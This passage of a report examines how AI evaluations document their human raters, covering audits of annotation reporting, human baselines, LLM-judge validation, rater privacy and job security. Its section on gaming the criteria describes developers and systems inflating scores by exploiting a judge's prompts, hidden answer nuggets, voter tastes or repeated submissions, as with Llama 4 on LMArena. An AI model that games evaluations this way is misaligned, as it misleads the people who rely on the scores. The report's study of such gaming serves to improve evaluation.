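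| Changes | From answer 41, the nurses failed answers that buried an emergency warning at the end. They did not rescore the first 40 |
| Disagreements | D1 read the 12 disputed answers without the judge's scores and passed 8. Reasons in the file |
| Route into the score | 0.80 + (0.70 − 0.82) = 0.68 |
| Not recorded | Earlier drafts of the rubric, and M1's reasons for the pass mark |

With this record and its files, the hospital could test several of the company's choices. If an answer failed whenever either nurse failed it, 62 of the 100 would pass and the corrected score would be 0.80 + (0.62 − 0.82) = 60%. If an answer passed whenever either nurse passed it, 74 would pass and the score would be 72%, so the adjudication rule alone can change the result by 12 points.

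The choice between these two nurses matters less. N1's marks alone would give 67% and N2's alone 65%. Both are slightly below the published figure because the doctor passed two-thirds of the disputed answers.

The hospital could also rescore the first 40 answers by the nurses' later standard, which would lower the score to 64%. The file contains the 1-to-5 scores from both the nurses and the judge, so the hospital could try a pass mark of 3 as well.

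The record doesn't show what other nurses would have decided. To find out, the hospital would need new labels. It now has the answers and the rubric, so two of its own nurses could produce those labels in a little over eight hours each. The record also can't be used to determine whether N1's years in an emergency department made N1 stricter or more lenient, because it covers only one nurse with that background. The statement about AI tools could be false. Even if every entry is accurate, both nurses could have missed the same drug interaction.

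### Three tests from AI-assisted ethics research

Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, proposes three tests of whether documentation is adequate. Loi wrote them to help readers assess the authorship of ethics papers produced with AI, so they have to be adapted for evaluations. Loi rejects reproducibility as the reason for transparency in philosophy, since readers can assess an argument from the text without repeating the steps that led to it. Documentation serves a different purpose in an evaluation, because readers can't check a pass rate without knowing how the team produced it.

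The first test, attribution, is whether readers can tell where people used their judgement. The chatbot record does well on the nurses' marks, which the nurses gave before seeing a machine's verdict. It does less well on the rubric. It lists D1 as the writer, but if D1 started from an LLM's draft, readers would need that draft to see which criteria came from the doctor.

Documentation passes the test of intellectual trajectory if readers can follow how the work developed. Loi considers documentation inadequate, however long, if it shows only the polished result. Here the hospital can see the change at answer 41, but not how the rubric reached its first version or why M1 chose a pass mark of 4.

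Understanding and endorsement is the hardest test for the record to pass. In Loi's setting, it requires reasonable grounds to believe that the author understood the work and stands behind it. D1's reasons for the 12 disputed answers provide some evidence of understanding, but the record doesn't show whether the nurses endorse the published 68%. N1 might think the figure misleading because it counts a missed heart attack the same as vague advice about sleep. The company could add a line in which each evaluator agrees with the published claim or objects to it. Such a line would also have preserved the unease of OpenAI's testers about the GPT-4o update, whatever OpenAI then decided.

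Loi acknowledges that a record can pass such tests and still be fabricated, since an AI system could generate a plausible history of human corrections. Loi suggests using assessors with different priorities, because a fake that satisfies one may not satisfy another. In evaluations, someone else can check the record more directly by scoring a sample of the answers. If the new scores differ greatly from the recorded ones, the company should explain the difference, though it could be due to honest disagreement.

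Loi's own paper comes with an archive that records how AI models drafted passages and where Loi overrode them. Loi presents the archive as evidence that such documentation is feasible and leaves readers to judge whether it is adequate.

### Public, restricted and internal layers

The company may have good reason not to post the full record online, because it contains information such as patients' questions and details that could identify a nurse. The company can still give different parts to different readers. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, which houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends dividing disclosure in this way. Its guidance distinguishes the public, trusted actors such as governments and oversight bodies, and the developers or owners of the system. The guidance mainly addresses misuse and contamination,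 where test questions end up in the training data of later models, but the same division also suits records about people.

In the chatbot example, the public layer could contain the table above with the nurses' backgrounds described more broadly, plus the rubric, the judge's instructions, and the counts of agreement and disagreement. A restricted layer, open to the hospital or an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement, would add the answers and each nurse's marks. The internal layer would hold names, contracts, and the key linking names to codes.

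Everyone could then see the human contribution, and a smaller group could inspect it. For this to work, the public layer has to state that the restricted layer exists, what it contains and who can apply to see it. Otherwise the company could satisfy readers with a summary and never let anyone check it.

The layers also help when annotators' privacy conflicts with outside scrutiny. To protect privacy, McMillan-Major and Bender advise teams to report demographics for the dataset as a whole rather than for each person. But an outsider can't test whether emergency nurses are stricter without knowing which marks are theirs. With a panel of two, even group figures reveal a lot. The company could publish only "two nurses with at least five years' experience" and keep the link between background and marks in the restricted layer.

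### What official guidance asks for

The Canadian guidance says evaluators should report the rubric given to human evaluators, the judge's prompt and model version, and how far people audited automated scores. Under the guidance, evaluators should also disclose their relationship with the developer, and the overall level of disclosure should depend on the system's risks and potential impact.

The guidance doesn't recommend reporting who the raters were, what each decided or how the team settled disagreements. A company could follow it closely and still publish only the nurses' final labels, and then nobody could calculate the 60% and 72% above. The guidance also recommends a confidence interval for almost every evaluation, but defines this as the range of scores to expect with a different set of similar questions, not with different raters.

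According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The Code exempts models already shown to be comparably safe, and companies that can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators need relevant academic or professional expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. They get adequate access to the model, which can include its internal activations and chains of thought.

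These requirements concern the outside evaluators' qualifications, but the hospital would want to know more than that about who judged. Documentation duties are separate, and the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* (2025) places those for models with systemic risk in Measure 10.1 of the Code's safety chapter.

Signing the Code is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules on these models from August 2, 2026. The Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to AI systems built on them. If the health-advice company built its chatbot on another firm's model, the chapter would cover that firm's evaluation of the model but not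 the company's evaluation of the chatbot.

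## What published evaluations say about their raters

The record for the health-advice chatbot is invented, and real papers usually give much less information. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined how 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025 reported 2,667 annotation tasks. The papers come from the leading publications in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and tests systems for handling human language.

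In an annotation task, people label or judge the same data under the same instructions, so one paper can contain several tasks. People judged a model's output in 1,423 of the tasks (53%). Most of the others produced datasets, so the findings cover labelling in general as well as evaluation.

### The reporting score

An LLM searched each paper for up to 21 details about the annotators and their work. The researchers then gave each task a score:

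reporting score = number of applicable details that the paper reports / number of details that apply to the task

Ten details apply to every task: the guidelines, the annotators' recruitment, training, expertise, language proficiency, education and pay, the number of annotators, the number of items, and any filtering of poor annotations. Others depend on the design. For example, agreement between annotators doesn't apply to a task with only one, and five demographic details apply only to subjective topics such as hate speech.

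Suppose a paper says only that "a registered nurse scored 100 answers". Only the ten universal details apply. The sentence gives the number of annotators, the number of items, the kind of person recruited and that person's expertise. The LLM was also told to count education as reported whenever the annotators were experts. Five of the ten details therefore count as reported, and the task scores 0.5, although readers know nothing about the rubric or whether the nurse worked for the company that built the chatbot. The score measures how many details a paper reports and weights them all equally.

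### What papers report and what they leave out

Papers usually reported recruitment (90.4% of tasks), expertise (86.5%) and the number of items (86.0%). They much less often released guidelines (34.1%) or reported language proficiency (24.0%) and training (18.7%). Readers can therefore usually learn that the annotators were, for example, graduate students, but not what instructions they had or whether they were trained.

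Even the high figures overstate how much papers report about their annotators. The 86.5% for expertise includes 1,061 tasks that the LLM classified as needing no special knowledge, whether or not the paper described the annotators' expertise. Of the other 1,606 tasks, 1,245 (78%) came with a description, which is only 47% of all tasks. The bar for recruitment is also low, since a paper counts as reporting it if it mentions crowdworkers, even if it doesn't say how they were found or who was turned away.

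The education figures have a similar problem. The LLM counted education as reported for 1,064 tasks, but up to 855 of these may have been counted only because the annotators were experts.

Throughout the period, papers left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control more often when people evaluated models than when they created datasets. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that some of the model evaluation papers may not disclose that their authors did the rating. That omission would be especially unfortunate because authors may want their own system to win. Papers acknowledged using only authors as raters for 251 tasks, about 9% of the total.

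The gap may exist because other researchers will use a dataset and need its documentation, while a human evaluation may take up only one paragraph near the end of a paper about something else. The omissions are no less serious for that, because the paper's main claim may depend on that paragraph.

### Did the 2022 checklist help?

In 2022, NLP conferences introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data, annotators and ethics. Researchers already had more detailed forms, such as data statements and HEDS, but the checklist was part of submitting a paper. Reporting of several details was higher afterwards:

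| Detail | Share of tasks reporting it, 2018–2021 | Share of tasks reporting it, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Total number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Annotators per item | 68.9% | 63.2% |
| Compensation | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| Released guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Filtering afterwards | 28.1% | 23.9% |

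A before-and-after comparison can't separate the checklist's effect from a trend that had already begun. Kunilovskaya and colleagues therefore fitted an interrupted time series:

score = a + b × time + c × (1 from 2022 onwards, otherwise 0) + d × time × (1 from 2022 onwards, otherwise 0)

Here b is the trend before the checklist, c is any sudden jump, and d is any change in the trend. Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, made a small jump in 2022, and then rose more slowly than before. The researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement.

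The checklist may still have helped. It drew on one that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had introduced in 2021, so some authors may have changed their habits early. Scores at three major conferences also became more alike after 2022, which could mean that the checklist helped the weaker ones catch up. But the growing number of model evaluations doesn't fully explain the slowdown, because scores for dataset tasks levelled off at about the same time.

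### How far to trust the audit

The researchers hand-coded 72 tasks from 41 papers to test the LLM, Gemini-3.1-Pro. It matched their final labels 79.9% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha 0.61), while two human coders matched each other 79.2% of the time (alpha 0.59). But the LLM matched only 59% of the labels for recruitment and 53% for expertise, the two details with the highest reporting rates. The human coders agreed with each other on expertise only 52% of the time.

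Some of these errors don't affect the reporting rate. If the LLM mistakes a mixed group of annotators for crowdworkers, it still correctly counts recruitment as reported. Errors about expertise matter more, because confusing "the paper doesn't say" with "the task needs no expertise" changes the rate. The hand-coded set also left out papers whose tasks the coders couldn't reliably separate, so the LLM may have made more mistakes on complicated papers in the full sample.

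The sample came from a search of titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "human evaluation". Papers that mention annotation so prominently probably describe it better than others, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that their rates may be optimistic. They compared the sample with a random one, in which 1,085 of 3,000 papers contained annotation. The statistically significant differences averaged 5.2 percentage points and went in both directions, though a few were as large as 16 to 18. The audit also covers only what papers report, so a team that trained its annotators but didn't mention it counts the same as a team that gave no training.

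Hand-coding the 41 papers cost about €6,300 in staff time, or roughly €150 per paper. Using the LLM on the large sample of 1,603 papers cost €8,300, or about €5 per paper. At that price, a conference could audit its papers every year, although it would still need some hand-coding to check which of the LLM's answers are reliable.

### Human baselines

In some evaluations, people take the same test as the AI system instead of grading its answers. Their score is the human baseline, and claims that a model is "superhuman" often depend on it. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 papers that introduced tests of visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, 28 gave a human score but not the number of people behind it, and 21 gave both. One paper mentioned a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. An LLM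 helped find the relevant passages, but people checked every entry, so extraction errors are less of a concern here than in the larger audit.

Kang and colleagues also tested how much the missing details matter. They gave 153 people questions, most with two possible answers, from ten of these tests. People got 67% right when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, but just 6 beat those who had unlimited time.

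The 14-point difference overstates how much reasonable designs vary, because few researchers would choose an 80-millisecond glimpse as a baseline. Accuracy still differed when people had unlimited time with the image, at 76% if they saw the question only afterwards and 81% if they also saw it beforehand. A paper could report either figure as "human performance".

The published baselines were sometimes much higher. On V\*, which tests small details in large images, the original paper reported almost 99% for people, while the best result in the new experiment was 61%. The new participants couldn't zoom in and answered only a sample of the questions, so the original figure may be correct for people with a better view. The V\* paper was the only one that gave the screen resolution, but Kang and colleagues couldn't explain the difference from that alone.

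### Two validation appendices

Some papers do describe their raters, but put the numbers in an appendix. In their experiment on how a model's description affects people's ratings, Morabito and colleagues used GPT-5 to score the quality of participants' work. The methods section says that the judge's correlation with human raters was similar to the raters' correlation with each other. According to the appendix, the averages were 0.301 and 0.298. They are indeed similar, but both are low, and they hide large differences between the tasks:

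| Task | Two people | Judge and the mean of three people | Expected for a fourth person and that mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recreating an image | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Writing to an employer | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Inventing acronyms | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The last column isn't in the paper. It is there because the two published averages aren't directly comparable, although the paper's limitations section describes them as the same statistic. The human figure compares individual raters, while the judge's figure compares it with the mean of three raters. A mean is less noisy than one person's score, so it is easier to correlate with. If r is the average correlation between two equally reliable raters, a fourth rater's expected correlation with the mean of the other three is:

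r / √((1 + 2r) / 3)

By this standard, the judge did somewhat better than a person on images and worse on the two writing tasks. Each correlation is based on only 54 submissions and could easily be off by 0.1 or more, so the exact differences are uncertain.

The low correlations matter because the study found that the description had no significant effect on the quality of people's work, and random errors in the judge's scores would make a real effect harder to detect. The judge did give significantly higher scores to work done with more capable models, so its scores were not purely random. They also correlated much more strongly with the human raters' scores for work done with Claude models (0.48) than with GPT models (0.18).

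According to the appendix, the raters were five volunteers from the researchers' own lab, ranging from undergraduates to faculty. Three of them scored each task. They knew the general aims of the project, but not which model a participant had used, how the web page had described it, or what score the judge had given.

The second appendix is from *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment on how 388 employees of the retailer Gap used Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Pairs who had to follow a strict protocol for using Copilot together wrote documents that scored about 5 points lower, out of 22, than those of pairs who worked as they liked. GPT-4o-mini scored the documents. Eight trained people, working in pairs, checked a sample without knowing the LLM's scores or which group had written each document. Of the 96 documents in the sample,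 61 received complete ratings from both raters.

The LLM gave these documents 15.6 points on average, and the people gave them 10.7. The gap of 4.9 points is about as large as the protocol's apparent effect, but it would cancel out if it were the same for both groups. The gap did not differ significantly between the groups, though a sample this small could miss a moderate difference.

The main text reports the gap in points and the rank correlations between the LLM and the human average. The correlations were 0.79 for documents by pairs and 0.58 for those by individuals. The main text also gives a weighted kappa of 0.21 between the human raters. Weighted kappa counts a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. Only the appendix gives the LLM's weighted kappas of −0.40 with the first rater in each rater pair and −0.21 with the second. Taken literally, these negative values mean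 that the LLM agreed with people less than chance would predict.

That is hard to reconcile with the rank correlations. A common version of weighted kappa penalises disagreements by the square of their size. For a large sample, it is approximately:

weighted kappa = 2 × covariance / (variance of the LLM's scores + variance of the person's scores + (difference between their means)²)

The covariance is positive if documents that score highly with the LLM also tend to score highly with the person. In that case, a generous LLM moves kappa towards zero but not below it, because the denominator can't be negative. For the documents by pairs, the LLM was 4.2 points more generous. If both sets of scores had a standard deviation of 6 points and a correlation of 0.79, kappa would be about 0.63. The appendix reports kappas of −0.41 and −0.26 for these documents, but also an intraclass correlation of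 0.61, which is close to the calculated value.

Penalising disagreements in proportion to their size would give a different number, but it should still be positive because the rankings are so similar. The appendix doesn't say which weights the researchers used. An error or an unusual calculation therefore seems more likely than a judge that really disagreed with people this badly. The raw scores would show which explanation is right, but Farach and colleagues say confidentiality agreements prevent them from sharing the LLM's scores publicly.

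Without the appendix, nobody outside the team would have known there was a question. The two human raters agreed only modestly, which also suggests a problem with the rubric. If trained people can't agree on how good a document is, their scores can't settle whether it deserves 11 points or 16, however closely the LLM's ranking matches theirs.

### Developers' model reports

Companies that build leading AI models also describe their evaluations in reports released with new models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a standard for how these reports should present tests related to chemistry and biology. Under the standard, if a test has a human baseline, the report should give the number of participants, their qualifications, how the company recruited them, their results, and the conditions they worked under, including what resources they could use. If there is no baseline, the report should explain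 why a comparison with people would be inappropriate or infeasible.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports by three leading developers from spring 2025 with this standard. All three developers included several of the recommended details, but they included many details inconsistently, and a few didn't appear in any of the reports. The comparison suggests that developers could easily improve their reports by copying one another's best practices. It covers one area of testing and reports that are more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about how developers describe their human graders today.

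The missing details can change what a result means. An overall figure can depend heavily on one or two people, as with the five nurses. If a report says that experts preferred the new model in 60% of comparisons, readers would want to know how many experts there were, whether any worked for the developer, and whether any could tell which answer came from the new model.

### The Llama 4 votes

Sometimes a dispute leads an evaluator to publish more. In April 2025, users of LMArena, now called Arena, questioned its results for Meta's model Llama 4 Maverick. Meta had entered an "experimental" version that differed from the public release. LMArena said in a statement, which the blogger Willison (2025) quoted on April 8, that Meta should have made it clearer that this version had been customised to appeal to human voters. It promised to test the public version, update its policies and release more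 than 2,000 head-to-head comparisons. LMArena put these in an online viewer where people could browse the conversations and outcomes.

According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the release included users' prompts, the models' answers and the users' preferences. Readers could see that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. They could also look for comparisons in which they disagreed with the voter, or count how often the longer answer won. With 2,000 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so readers could detect even fairly small patterns.

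If long answers often won, the reason could be their length or that they were more helpful. To test this, an outsider could remove the emoticons and formatting, shorten the answers without changing their substance, and ask new raters to compare them. This test is possible because the release included the full answers as well as the votes.

The public version came 32nd on the leaderboard, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be "way at the top", in remarks Willison (2025) quoted on May 1. He took this as a sign that such benchmarks are easy to game. The voters may still have reported their preferences honestly, but their votes for the customised version did not necessarily apply to the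 public one.

The release was small compared with the rest of the site's data. By that month, LMArena had evaluated more than 400 models and released 1.5 million user prompts for research, according to its *Two Year Celebration* (2025). A prompt without the answers and the vote does not show how the user judged the answers.

Readers could also learn very little about the voters from the prompts, answers and preferences alone. They couldn't tell whether 2,000 people had voted once each or 50 people had voted 40 times each, whether programmers had judged the programming questions, or whether regular users had learned to recognise the experimental model by its emoticons. An anonymous code for each voter would have shown how many times each person voted without revealing anyone's name.

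## Obstacles to recording and publishing

Replacing a rater's name with an anonymous code doesn't always protect their identity. A few background details, or the marks they gave, can be enough to identify them.

### Privacy

Suppose the health-advice company replaces its two nurses with 400 raters from an agency. It publishes every mark under the rater's code, next to the rater's age band, profession and country. A reader who knows somebody who did this work can narrow the list quickly:

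| What the reader knows | Raters who still fit |
|---|---|
| Took part | 400 |
| Nurse | 60 |
| Nurse in Portugal | 6 |
| Nurse in Portugal, aged 55 to 59 | 1 |

The reader can now look up every mark that nurse gave.

A set of scores can identify the nurse even if the company leaves out age. Suppose the nurse once described in an online forum how they had scored six of the answers. If two raters give the same score half the time, another rater has a 0.5⁶, or 1 in 64, chance of matching all six. The expected number of matches among the other five Portuguese nurses is 5/64, or about 0.08, so the post probably matches only one person's scores. With 12 known scores, a reader wouldn't need the country or the profession, because the expected number of matches among the other 399 raters is about 0.1. In practice, a reader would need somewhat more scores, since strict raters tend to match other strict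 raters.

The company could merge categories until at least five raters share every published combination. The nurse might then be listed as "a health professional over 40 in southern Europe". Readers then couldn't check whether nurses are stricter than pharmacists, and merging does nothing about the forum post. Giving raters new codes for each evaluation limits how much someone can learn by identifying a rater in one of them, but it also stops outsiders from noticing that the same strict rater worked on three evaluations.

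Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, coded marks are personal data when the company holding them can link the codes to names. A company may not process special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or, under further conditions, scientific research. These categories include ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health, sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone.

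EU data protection law treats ethnicity as a special category of personal data, but not age, profession or country. Data statements include a field for ethnicity, so a European team needs a legal ground before it can fill in that field. Evaluators' marks can also be sensitive. A nurse who fails every answer that explains how to get an abortion may be revealing a religious belief, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the stricter rules for special categories cover data that reveal such facts indirectly.

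Consent is a weak basis for collecting this information from raters, because the law requires that they be free to refuse, and those who fear losing work may not feel free. An optional questionnaire run by someone other than the employer is fairer. But if only 40 of 60 nurses answer it, their answers may not represent the other 20.

### Breaches at firms that supply raters

Companies that supply raters hold much more personal data than they need to record judgements. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help improve AI models, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Mercor mainly supplies training data, but a supplier of evaluators would need similar personal data to recruit and pay them.

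In March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI services. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), this gave an intruder access to some of the company's systems from March 24 to 30, and the intruder downloaded experts' personal information. Mercor (2026) said in a public update that the breach affected sensitive information for only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it had no evidence of fraudulent use. It didn't give a number, but one expert in a thousand would be almost 5,000 people.

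The lawsuits allege a larger loss. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by the law firm Hausfeld, summarises a complaint that cites reports of 211 gigabytes of candidate records, including Social Security numbers, and about 3 terabytes of video and identity data, including interview recordings and government identity documents. Mercor hasn't confirmed these amounts. By late April the company faced at least seven class actions, according to *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026).

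Carelessness can also expose files. Scale AI, another large supplier of training data, left private emails and confidential project material for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone could open and, in some cases, edit. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reported this from an investigation by Business Insider.

The hospital that is considering the chatbot needs to know that N1 is a nurse, but not who N1 is. Somebody can check N1's nursing licence once and note in the record who checked it and when, without including the licence itself. The company can also delete the key that links codes to names after, say, a year, but then nobody can ask N1 about a disputed mark or confirm that N1 exists.

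### Raters' jobs

A record that lets outsiders follow one rater's decisions lets the rater's employer do the same. Using codes in place of raters' names offers little protection, because whoever assigned the answers knows which rater received which ones.

Raters often have little job security. Business Insider spoke to contractors doing AI training work through Uber. Uber had told two of them to expect flexible schedules and 20 to 40 hours a week, with management setting the number. At least 70% of those hours had to fall between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Pacific time. Some contractors got close to full-time work, while others got no hours and were advised to check again the following week. One lost the job about a week after starting, in an email that gave no reason.

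In some cases, monitoring may capture much more than marks. Lawsuits against Mercor allege that a data breach exposed screenshots of contractors' computers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*.

These accounts come from a few people and some untested legal claims, so they don't show how common such treatment is among raters. But people who can lose their hours without explanation have a reason to give the marks they think the client wants. Munir and colleagues conclude from their review, which is mainly about training labels, that data workers in precarious jobs put compliance ahead of their honest judgement to avoid losing money.

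The effect on a published result could be hard to spot. In the earlier example of five nurses and 100 answers, two nurses disagreed with the majority on the same 20 answers because those answers didn't say when to call an ambulance. If the agency dismisses anyone who agrees with the majority less than 85% of the time, it will dismiss both nurses. The other three agree on all 100 answers, so kappa rises to 1 and the pass rate stays at 70%. The evaluation then looks more reliable, even though it has lost the two nurses who noticed the missing advice. If they had known about the threshold, they might have passed the 20 answers to keep their jobs, and the record would not show their objection.

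Employers still have to deal with careless raters. One compromise is to judge raters' performance only on planted answers that have a clearly correct verdict, and to forbid the agency by contract from using their other marks to decide pay or dismissal. If one answer in ten is planted, the company pays for about 11% more rating, and it has to trust the agency to follow the contract.

Confidentiality clauses, which are common in this work, can also stop raters from reporting that the company's record is false, even though the raters may be the only people who know. A clause could keep the test questions secret but leave raters free to describe their instructions and how they worked. A rater might then reveal too much, and a nervous rater might stay silent anyway.

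### Gaming the criteria

A developer that knows how evaluators will score its system can raise the score without improving the system. If the chatbot company learns that the nurses fail answers that bury an emergency warning, it could open every answer, even one about a mild rash, with advice to call an ambulance if symptoms get worse. More answers would meet that criterion, but users would learn to skip the first line.

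In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much such knowledge helps a system that writes reports with citations. They used 19 report requests and ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. For each request, human assessors had read relevant documents and written a set of usually 10 to 20 questions with correct answers, without help from an LLM. These questions and answers were the nuggets, as in Dietz's annotation tool. An LLM judge then checked which nuggets each report covered and whether the cited documents supported its sentences.

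The researchers' own system, Crucible, normally guesses what the nuggets might be, finds passages that address its guesses, and assembles them into a report. The team gave it two kinds of inside knowledge:

| What Crucible knew | Change from its normal score |
|---|---|
| The judge's prompt for checking citations, used to discard sentences that would fail | Citation support up 18% to 20% |
| The assessors' nuggets | Share of nuggets covered up 44% to 59% |

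With the nuggets and the judge's prompts together, Crucible scored 0.97 to 0.99 on all four of the study's measures.

The researchers don't regard these scores as real achievements. They compared two reports on one request, about lawsuits against Bayer, and couldn't agree on whether the normal report or the one written with inside knowledge contained more relevant facts. One of them found the citations in the report written with inside knowledge more faithful. This comparison can't settle whether the scores reflect real achievements, because it covered only one pair of reports and the researchers judged them themselves.

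In a 2025 competition, filtering raised one team's citation support from 0.83 to 0.99 on a task scored by an LLM judge, and the team's various methods all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. On a separate task where people checked the citations, the methods ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks differed, so the score levels aren't directly comparable, but scores varied much more between methods on the task that people checked.

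Some of the improvement from building an LLM judge into a search system is real. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* reports that human assessors also rate the results of real search systems higher after an LLM judge reorders them. But the judge's ranking of such systems agrees less with the human ranking. Dietz and colleagues cite earlier work in which Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.89, but fell to 0.63 once the systems included parts of the judge. Among the top ten systems it was only 0.38.

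The researchers' main remedy is blinded testing, in which developers submit a system to a platform that runs it on hidden material, so the developers never see the nuggets. Outsiders can't see them either, and have to trust whoever runs the platform. Secrecy may also fail if the nuggets are easy to guess. Crucible correctly predicted one about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a particular plaintiff. The researchers expect more such overlap when an LLM proposes the nuggets and people only filter them, which is another reason to ask the experts first.

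In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend that test makers publish a test's design but keep its content secret. The design covers what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The content includes the questions, the answer keys and the rules for turning outputs into a score. They model this on the SAT, the American college admissions test. Its questions stay secret before use, but its owner publishes the specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

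The paper supports this with five case studies and economic theory, but no new measurements. In one of the economic models it cites, an evaluator names several measures but hides their weights, so the people being evaluated have to work on all of them. Hiding the weights can work better than full openness if those people dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the evaluator does. It is an open question whether AI developers fit that description.

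The proposed split is awkward for human judgements. Truong and colleagues list scoring criteria under design, which they would publish, and scoring thresholds under content, which they would hide. The chatbot's rubric could then be public while its pass mark stayed secret, and the hospital couldn't work out what would happen with a pass mark of 3. Knowing the design can also help a developer score higher. Crucible, built with the scoring method in mind, beat a similar system designed for another evaluation by at least 16% on every measure, though the two differed in other ways.

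Publishing later would suit the chatbot evaluation better. The company could keep everything secret until it has finished scoring, then release the rubric, the pass mark and the marks, and write new questions for the next round. Each round would need about 17 more hours of nursing time for a new calibration set, plus the doctor's time. The company would also have to assume that the underlying model's developer has the old questions, because testing a model through its developer's servers sends the questions to the developer.

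Facts about the raters are much less useful for gaming an evaluation than an answer key is. A developer who knows that N1 worked in an emergency department for ten years might get a hint about N1's taste.

Developers can also learn what raters like by entering many versions of a model. Truong and colleagues repeat a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the strongest. If all 27 had been equally good, the luckiest would still have looked about two standard errors better than average. With a standard error of one percentage point, luck alone would add about two points to the winner's score. More disclosure is the remedy here, since stating how many versions a developer tried takes almost no effort and lets readers discount the winner's score.

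### Judges who know their names will appear

Raters who expect their names to be published may take more care to be fair, or may give the marks that cause the least trouble. The best evidence on this comes from figure skating, where the rules on naming judges have changed twice.

After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Olympics, in which judges agreed to favour each other's skaters, the International Skating Union stopped showing which judge had given which mark. It hoped to make such deals harder to enforce, because judges could no longer prove to each other that they had marked as agreed. But the change also prevented outsiders from checking individual judges' marks.

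In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, Zitzewitz (2014) examined the advantage a skater gets from having a judge of the same nationality on the panel, which combines the judge's own favouritism with any votes the judge has traded for. This advantage increased slightly after the International Skating Union (ISU) made judging anonymous. Anonymity therefore doesn't seem to have solved the problem, but the ISU changed other parts of its judging system at the same time, so the increase may have had another cause.

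The ISU restored the judges' names from the 2016–17 season. BuzzFeed News then found that, across more than 1,600 performances, judges scored skaters from their own country 3.4 points higher than the average of the other judges on the panel. In a follow-up, it found a gap of 3.9 points at the 2018 Olympics. Judges clearly still favoured their compatriots without anonymity. Whether they did so less than before is unknown, because the marks published in the anonymous years can't be matched to individual judges.

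Publishing marks with judges' names at least lets outsiders measure the bias, and judges can also be sanctioned. Dumoulin and Mercier report in *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges* that the ISU suspended two Chinese judges whom it suspected of favouring Chinese skaters at the 2018 Games. Being named can also be unpleasant for judges. At the 2026 Olympics, a French ice dance judge came under heavy public scrutiny after a French pair beat the American favourites. BroBible's *Data Shows Clear Bias In Figure Skating Scoring At Winter Olympics* reported that the ISU defended the judging, saying that a range of scores is normal.

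Only part of this carries over to AI evaluation. A nurse who doesn't know which model wrote an answer can't easily favour it, whereas a skating judge can see who is skating. Pressure on the nurse is also more likely to come from an employer than from a national federation or angry fans. But one biased evaluator has more influence on a small panel. Averaging the marks of nine judges reduces one judge's 3.4 extra points to about 0.4, and skating also drops extreme marks. With only two nurses, a biased one supplies half the marks, and dropping extreme marks isn't an option.

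Here too, outsiders can check for favouritism only if they can connect individual marks with the rater's interests, though they don't need the rater's name. The chatbot record lists N2 as a company employee and N1 as an outside contractor, so the hospital can check whether N2 was kinder to the company's product. Of the 12 answers on which they disagreed, N2 passed five and N1 passed seven. This gives no sign of favouritism, but 12 disagreements are too few to rule it out. The drawback of codes is that somebody independent has to confirm that N1 is an outsider.

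### Cost and commercial secrecy

Figures for the cost of expert rating are patchy, and the prices mentioned earlier, for journalists and crowdworkers, are a poor guide to what a nurse or a psychiatrist would charge. Reliable figures for the cost of record-keeping are even harder to find. Kunilovskaya and colleagues report a cost of €6,300, but that was for reconstructing such details from other people's papers, not for recording them at the time.

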